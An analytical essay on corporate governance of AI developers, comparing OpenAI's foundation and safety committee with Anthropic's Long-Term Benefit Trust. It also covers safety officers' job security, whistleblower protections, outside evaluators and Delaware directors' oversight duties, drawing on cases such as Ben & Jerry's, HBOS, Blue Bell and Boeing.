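Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to do too little. A company needs investors' money, its founders are hard to replace and its employees own shares, so guardians will struggle to put the mission ahead of profit. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. They call guardians "agents without principals" because nobody can dismiss them for using their power badly and no contract rewards them for using it well. Guardians can therefore harm investors and also set back their own mission, an outcome Fried and Reiter call double trouble.

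Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would protect Ben & Jerry's social mission and choose their own successors. The arrangement worked quietly for about 20 years. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever investments, and lawsuits followed. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company the permanent right to sell the ice cream.

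Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the following months. The dispute can't explain all of that, because investors also reacted badly in January 2022 to Unilever's failed attempt to buy a large consumer health business.

Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's crisis as the second case of double trouble. The directors nearly wiped out the investors' stakes, Altman stayed, and the researchers who reportedly cared most about safety, including Sutskever and Murati, left to start rival companies. This example is weaker than Ben & Jerry's because, if the directors acted out of lost trust in Altman, making OpenAI safer may not have been their immediate aim. Sutskever and Murati also left months later, and nobody knows whether they would have stayed if the board had done nothing.

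They found only three companies with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with investors' interests, and the third, Anthropic, has not had a comparable crisis. Fried was also an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes. The argument is still useful for judging a safety veto, because a guardian who uses one clumsily may lose it. Three of the four directors who voted to remove Altman in November 2023 left the board afterward.

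Fried and Reiter expect OpenAI's guardians to be timid in the near future. Stopping work at OpenAI would protect the public less now that other companies have caught up and engineers could take an abandoned project to a rival. A delay could also reduce the money available to the causes that the OpenAI Foundation's directors choose to fund. The foundation owns 26 per cent of the company, so a delay that cut OpenAI's value by $1 billion would cost the foundation $260 million.

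### How independent is Anthropic's trust?

Anthropic chose the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose new trustees after consulting the company. These rules keep investors out of the selection but give the company a say in who oversees it. Stokel-Walker quotes Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, who calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

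The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who left in 2024 and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. The four in office in October 2026 were a global health executive, a national security specialist, a former central banker and a physicist, according to Lichtenberg. They may be excellent judges of a company's leadership, but they would probably need help to judge whether a safety team's test results justified a delay.

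The trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), which cites the company's share prospectus. The trust can advise, but its main power is to elect four of the seven directors. In April 2026, one of those four was Dario Amodei's sister Daniela. With every seat filled, dismissing Dario would take four votes. If Daniela voted against it, the trust's other three directors would need a fourth vote from a director the trust had not elected, or the trustees would have to replace her first.

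The designers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also let a large enough majority of stockholders change its rules without the trustees' consent, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes as "a kind of failsafe". Anthropic did not disclose how large the majority had to be. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a report that the votes of Amazon and Google, two of the largest investors, would not count.

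Fried and Reiter call this a kill switch and think it makes Anthropic safer for investors than OpenAI, because guardians who fear removal will avoid extreme decisions. They wrote before Anthropic published plans for a stock market listing, and those plans changed who can use the switch. If the founders' 50.1 per cent of general votes counts towards the majority, outside investors can't reach that majority alone.

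According to Mowshowitz, the founders can still overrule the trust with employees' support. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported earlier that employees' special shares would act as a tie-breaker on some issues. Anthropic may therefore have written into its formal rules the kind of alliance that got Altman reinstated, between a popular leader and employees with valuable shares.

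### The power to stop a release

OpenAI's safety committee has more direct power than Anthropic's trust. When the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed to OpenAI's reorganisation in 2025, they insisted that the foundation keep its Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not investors' financial interests.

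| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who normally decides on a release? | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from an internal safety group | Not clear from the share prospectus |
| Who outside management could stop it? | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The board, though no explicit rule sends release decisions there |
| Who chooses the guardians? | The foundation's existing directors | The existing trustees, after consulting the company |
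| Who could overrule the guardians? | No investor; the attorneys general could intervene | Probably the founders and employees acting together |

The committee has become more independent since OpenAI created it in May 2024. Altman was one of its first members but left that September. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, now sits only on the foundation's board, so he has no seat on the company's board to protect. Most of the foundation's other directors sit on both boards. Gioino reports that Altman selected the current board, although D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss him, is still on it.

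Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that the committee could ask for delays until the company met certain conditions, but he would not say whether it had ever done so. If it never has, managers may be preparing every release carefully because they expect scrutiny, or the committee may be seeing only what managers want it to see. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how often the committee asked for more tests and what happened next.

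Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that Anthropic's managers defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Without one, a board committee on safety and risk such as Anthropic's can question managers and advise the other directors, but can't stop a launch by itself. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, is closer to the decision. In 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. He is much harder to intimidate than a hired safety officer, but he also owns billions of dollars in Anthropic shares.

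### Safety officers who can lose their jobs

A committee that meets occasionally depends on employees to report problems. If the chief executive can dismiss those employees, a chief executive who fears losing their own job can put them under similar pressure.

Banks offer the best evidence on whether the standing of such officers matters. In "Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk" (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of the strength of risk management at large American bank groups. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer who was among its best-paid executives and was paid nearly as much as the chief executive, and if the directors on its risk committee were experienced and met often. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their share prices fell less on their worst days. From 1995 to 2010, banks with higher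 scores also tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses the following year.

Cautious banks may be more likely to appoint strong risk officers, so the officers may deserve less of the credit. The index also measures status and pay, not protection from dismissal. Still, it suggests that a safety officer ranked and paid well below the head of product may have little influence, regardless of the job description.

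A dispute at the British bank HBOS shows how hard it is to establish why a risk officer lost their job. In 2009, a year after the bank needed a rescue, its former head of regulatory risk, Paul Moore, told a parliamentary committee that HBOS had dismissed him after he warned that it was growing too fast. HBOS denied that this was the reason, and accountants it hired rejected his claims. European Union rules now prevent a bank from removing its head of risk unless the directors who supervise management approve. An AI company could voluntarily adopt the same rule for its head of safety.

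A chief executive can also weaken a safety team without dismissing anyone. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its team on long-term risks, co-led by Jan Leike, 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. When Leike resigned the following May, he wrote that the team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research. Fortune reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share. The company broke up the team after Leike resigned.

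Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, so he probably lost little by leaving. Less famous employees had more to lose. Vox reported that month that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the condition, saying it had never taken any shares back.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR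 was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public evidence can't show which account is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, but a company that wanted to punish critics would probably also accuse them of leaking. Either way, the dismissals could discourage others, and the three researchers wrote that they feared this had already happened.

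Slightly more fear among employees can change whether an executive hides a test result. Suppose ten employees know about the result, and each independently has a 4 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 34 per cent, which is just enough to deter an executive who is close to undecided. If a colleague's dismissal cut each person's chance of reporting to 2 per cent, the chance of exposure would fall to about 18 per cent, and the executive would again have reason to hide the result.

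### Whistleblowers and outside evaluators

American law protects some employees who report problems, but mostly when they report illegal conduct, and releasing a poorly tested model may not be illegal. At listed companies, federal law protects staff who report fraud against shareholders, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in large cases. Since Anthropic's listing, these rules could cover an employee who thought the company had misled investors about its safety testing, but probably not one who only thought the tests were too short.

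California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

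The act covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious safety incidents. It protects reports to state or federal authorities and to people inside the company who can deal with the problem, but not to journalists or private evaluators. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and brief their directors on it every quarter. These briefings may help a board as much as the ban on retaliation does, because they give directors information that the chief executive has not selected.

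Outside evaluators can give directors another source of information. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff the employee-like access that Amodei had promised, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can remove some confidential details. The following month OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

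Anthropic gave METR inside access, and in November METR said that the company's August risk report had understated how much Anthropic's AI development was speeding up. Anthropic removed from the published version of METR's assessment most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, arguing that the evidence could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

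A nervous executive would find it hard to intimidate outside evaluators, because they don't work for the company. But their access depends on the company's consent, and they may hesitate to embarrass it if they expect it to decide whether to renew their agreement. They also can't stop a release. In terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, they make the directors more likely to be well informed, which helps only if the directors are willing to act.

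### What the law requires of directors

Directors of companies registered in Delaware, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have a legal duty to oversee serious risks. Since a 1996 case about the health company Caremark, shareholders have been able to sue directors who made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems, or who set one up and then deliberately ignored its warnings. These suits are very hard to win, and for years courts dismissed most of them early.

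*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was more favorable to shareholders. It concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. Managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report such warnings to it. The Delaware Supreme Court decided that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and let the shareholders' case continue. The two sides later settled for $60 million.

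A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety before the 737 MAX crashes and that the directors did not discuss it regularly. They also alleged that the board treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The judge let the claims against the directors proceed, and the case settled for $237.5 million. Insurers paid the settlement, so the directors lost no money, though their reputations suffered.

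Safety is at least as central to an AI company as it is to an aircraft maker, so an AI company's directors would be unwise to leave it off their agenda. But the Blue Bell and Boeing rulings only require a board to listen, and they leave the choice of safety margin to the directors. Directors who heard the safety team's request for four more weeks, discussed it and refused would probably have met their duty. Blue Bell and Boeing were also subject to detailed safety regulations, while AI companies have far fewer. Delaware courts seldom punish directors for misjudging a business risk.

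In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that the duty also applies to officers, who must oversee their own areas and report serious warnings upwards. A head of safety who kept a dangerous test result from the board to please the chief executive could therefore face a lawsuit.

Public benefit status further protects directors who choose caution. Fried and Reiter explain that neither Delaware's statute nor its courts specify how directors should balance profits against the public's interests and the company's mission. A decision stands if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it and reached a conclusion that some reasonable person could support. The directors of either company could therefore approve a costly delay with little fear of losing in court.

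The same freedom protects directors who decide to hurry, except that OpenAI's directors must put the mission first on safety. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, not the people a model might harm. At a listed company, those shareholders need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, $2 million worth is about 24,000 shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could act if the OpenAI Foundation neglected its mission, but Fried and Reiter warn that they may lack the will, resources or political influence to do so effectively.
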